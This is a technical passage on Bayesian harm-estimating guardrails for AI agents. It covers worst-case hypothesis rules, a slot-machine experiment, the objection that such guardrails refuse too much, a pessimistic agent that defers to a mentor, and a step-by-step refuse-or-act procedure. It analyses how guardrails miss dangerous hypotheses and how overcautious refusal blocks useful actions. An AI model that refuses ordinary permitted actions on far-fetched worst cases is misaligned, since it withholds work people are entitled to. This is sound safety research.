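The worst-case rule doesn't use an average, so a single draw of the right hypothesis is enough and a huge weight doesn't distort the result. But the guardrail still has to find that hypothesis, and any error from an incomplete search makes its estimate of the highest harm too low.

If we treat each group in the running example as one hypothesis and set α to 0.005, the overlooked family counts as plausible and the familiar one does not. The guardrail should refuse because of the overlooked family, but the skewed proposal fails to sample that family in 90.5 percent of runs, as before. With α at 0.0005, the familiar family also counts as plausible, and the guardrail refuses in every run. It would also refuse in every run if the overlooked family did not exist and acting were worth 0.8.

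The rule also depends on how the posterior is divided into hypotheses. If the overlooked family consisted of a thousand hypotheses with a mass of 0.00001 each, none would count as plausible at α = 0.005, although together they would be as probable as before. Splitting the family this way would not change an average. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most probable hypotheses, as one way to search for them.

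In a slot-machine experiment, Bengio and colleagues compared the two worst-case rules with the posterior average and with a guardrail given the true hypothesis. There was no search error, because a computer could check all 1,024 hypotheses. The machine exploded when a payout exceeded roughly the best arm's expected payout, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. The agent favoured arms with high estimated payouts.

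With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions. The simpler rule was about as cautious as a low α, though its assumptions did not hold in this setting.

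They also checked how often the worst-case figure was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But the guarantee is weak here, because each hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 percent confidence needs an α below 0.00005. The high success rate also came mostly from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a high α usually gave too low a figure, so a good overall success rate can hide failures on the more dangerous actions.

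### The objection of overcaution

A rule that judges each action by the most alarming plausible hypothesis may never allow anything useful. Bengio and colleagues concede that some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and they leave open how to limit this problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, claiming a large enough disaster could rule out almost any action. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help a guardrail, which also has to judge thousands of ordinary actions.

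One reply from Ord and colleagues does apply to guardrails. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Such risks cancel when a guardrail compares the harm from acting with the harm from refusing, as the 2026 design does, but not when it uses only the worst case for acting.

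Cohen and Hutter (2020) offer a different answer in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of the posterior, such as 95 percent, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be human. To decide when, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin.

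They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the one to cause it, although the mentor still may. The proofs assume that the true model is among those considered, and running the agent would take far too much computation. Bengio and colleagues mention a mentor as a plausible way to limit overcaution in their rule but have not proved a similar result for that rule.

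When a guardrail can draw only a limited number of hypotheses, the worst-case rule seems more useful for deciding when to sample more than for deciding when to refuse. A hypothesis that predicts serious harm and fits the data is a good reason to search for similar ones. The decision to refuse should still depend on the combined posterior probability of these hypotheses.

### A procedure

The following steps combine these methods.

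1. Before sampling, set *G*, *L* and the risk of refusing, and calculate the threshold. Use the loss if harm occurs, without a discount for its being unlikely.
2. Look for earlier submissions of the same or a similar action, and pool their draws with the new ones.
3. Draw hypotheses from a mixture of the posterior sampler and the skewed one. Compute the weights from prior × likelihood, and estimate the harm probability without shrinking large weights.
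4. Add hypotheses from other sources, such as a Markov chain or a human critic. If distinct harmful hypotheses already hold enough posterior mass to exceed the threshold, refuse.
5. State the chance *m* of a missed family and the mass it might have, using tests with planted families and an allowance for errors in the likelihood and the prior. Calculate the corrected harm probability.
6. Work out whether a further batch of draws is worth its cost, preferring a source that has not yet contributed. If it is, make the draws and return to step 4.
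7. When more draws are no longer worthwhile, act if the corrected figure is below the threshold. Otherwise refuse, or pass the decision to a person.
8. Log the corrected figure, the number of attempts and the outcome, and check the total against the limit for the whole deployment.

Suppose the guardrail in the running example has made its 1,000 skewed draws and none came from the overlooked family. At step 5, *m* is 0.475 and the corrected figure is 0.00575. At step 6, the guardrail makes 400 draws from the posterior sampler. If the family exists, at least one draw comes from it 98 percent of the time, and the guardrail refuses. If no draw comes from it, *m* falls to 0.016 and the corrected figure to 0.0012, and the guardrail acts. The share of runs in which it wrongly allows the dangerous action falls from 90.5 percent to 1.6 percent, provided the posterior sampler reaches the family as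 often as it should.
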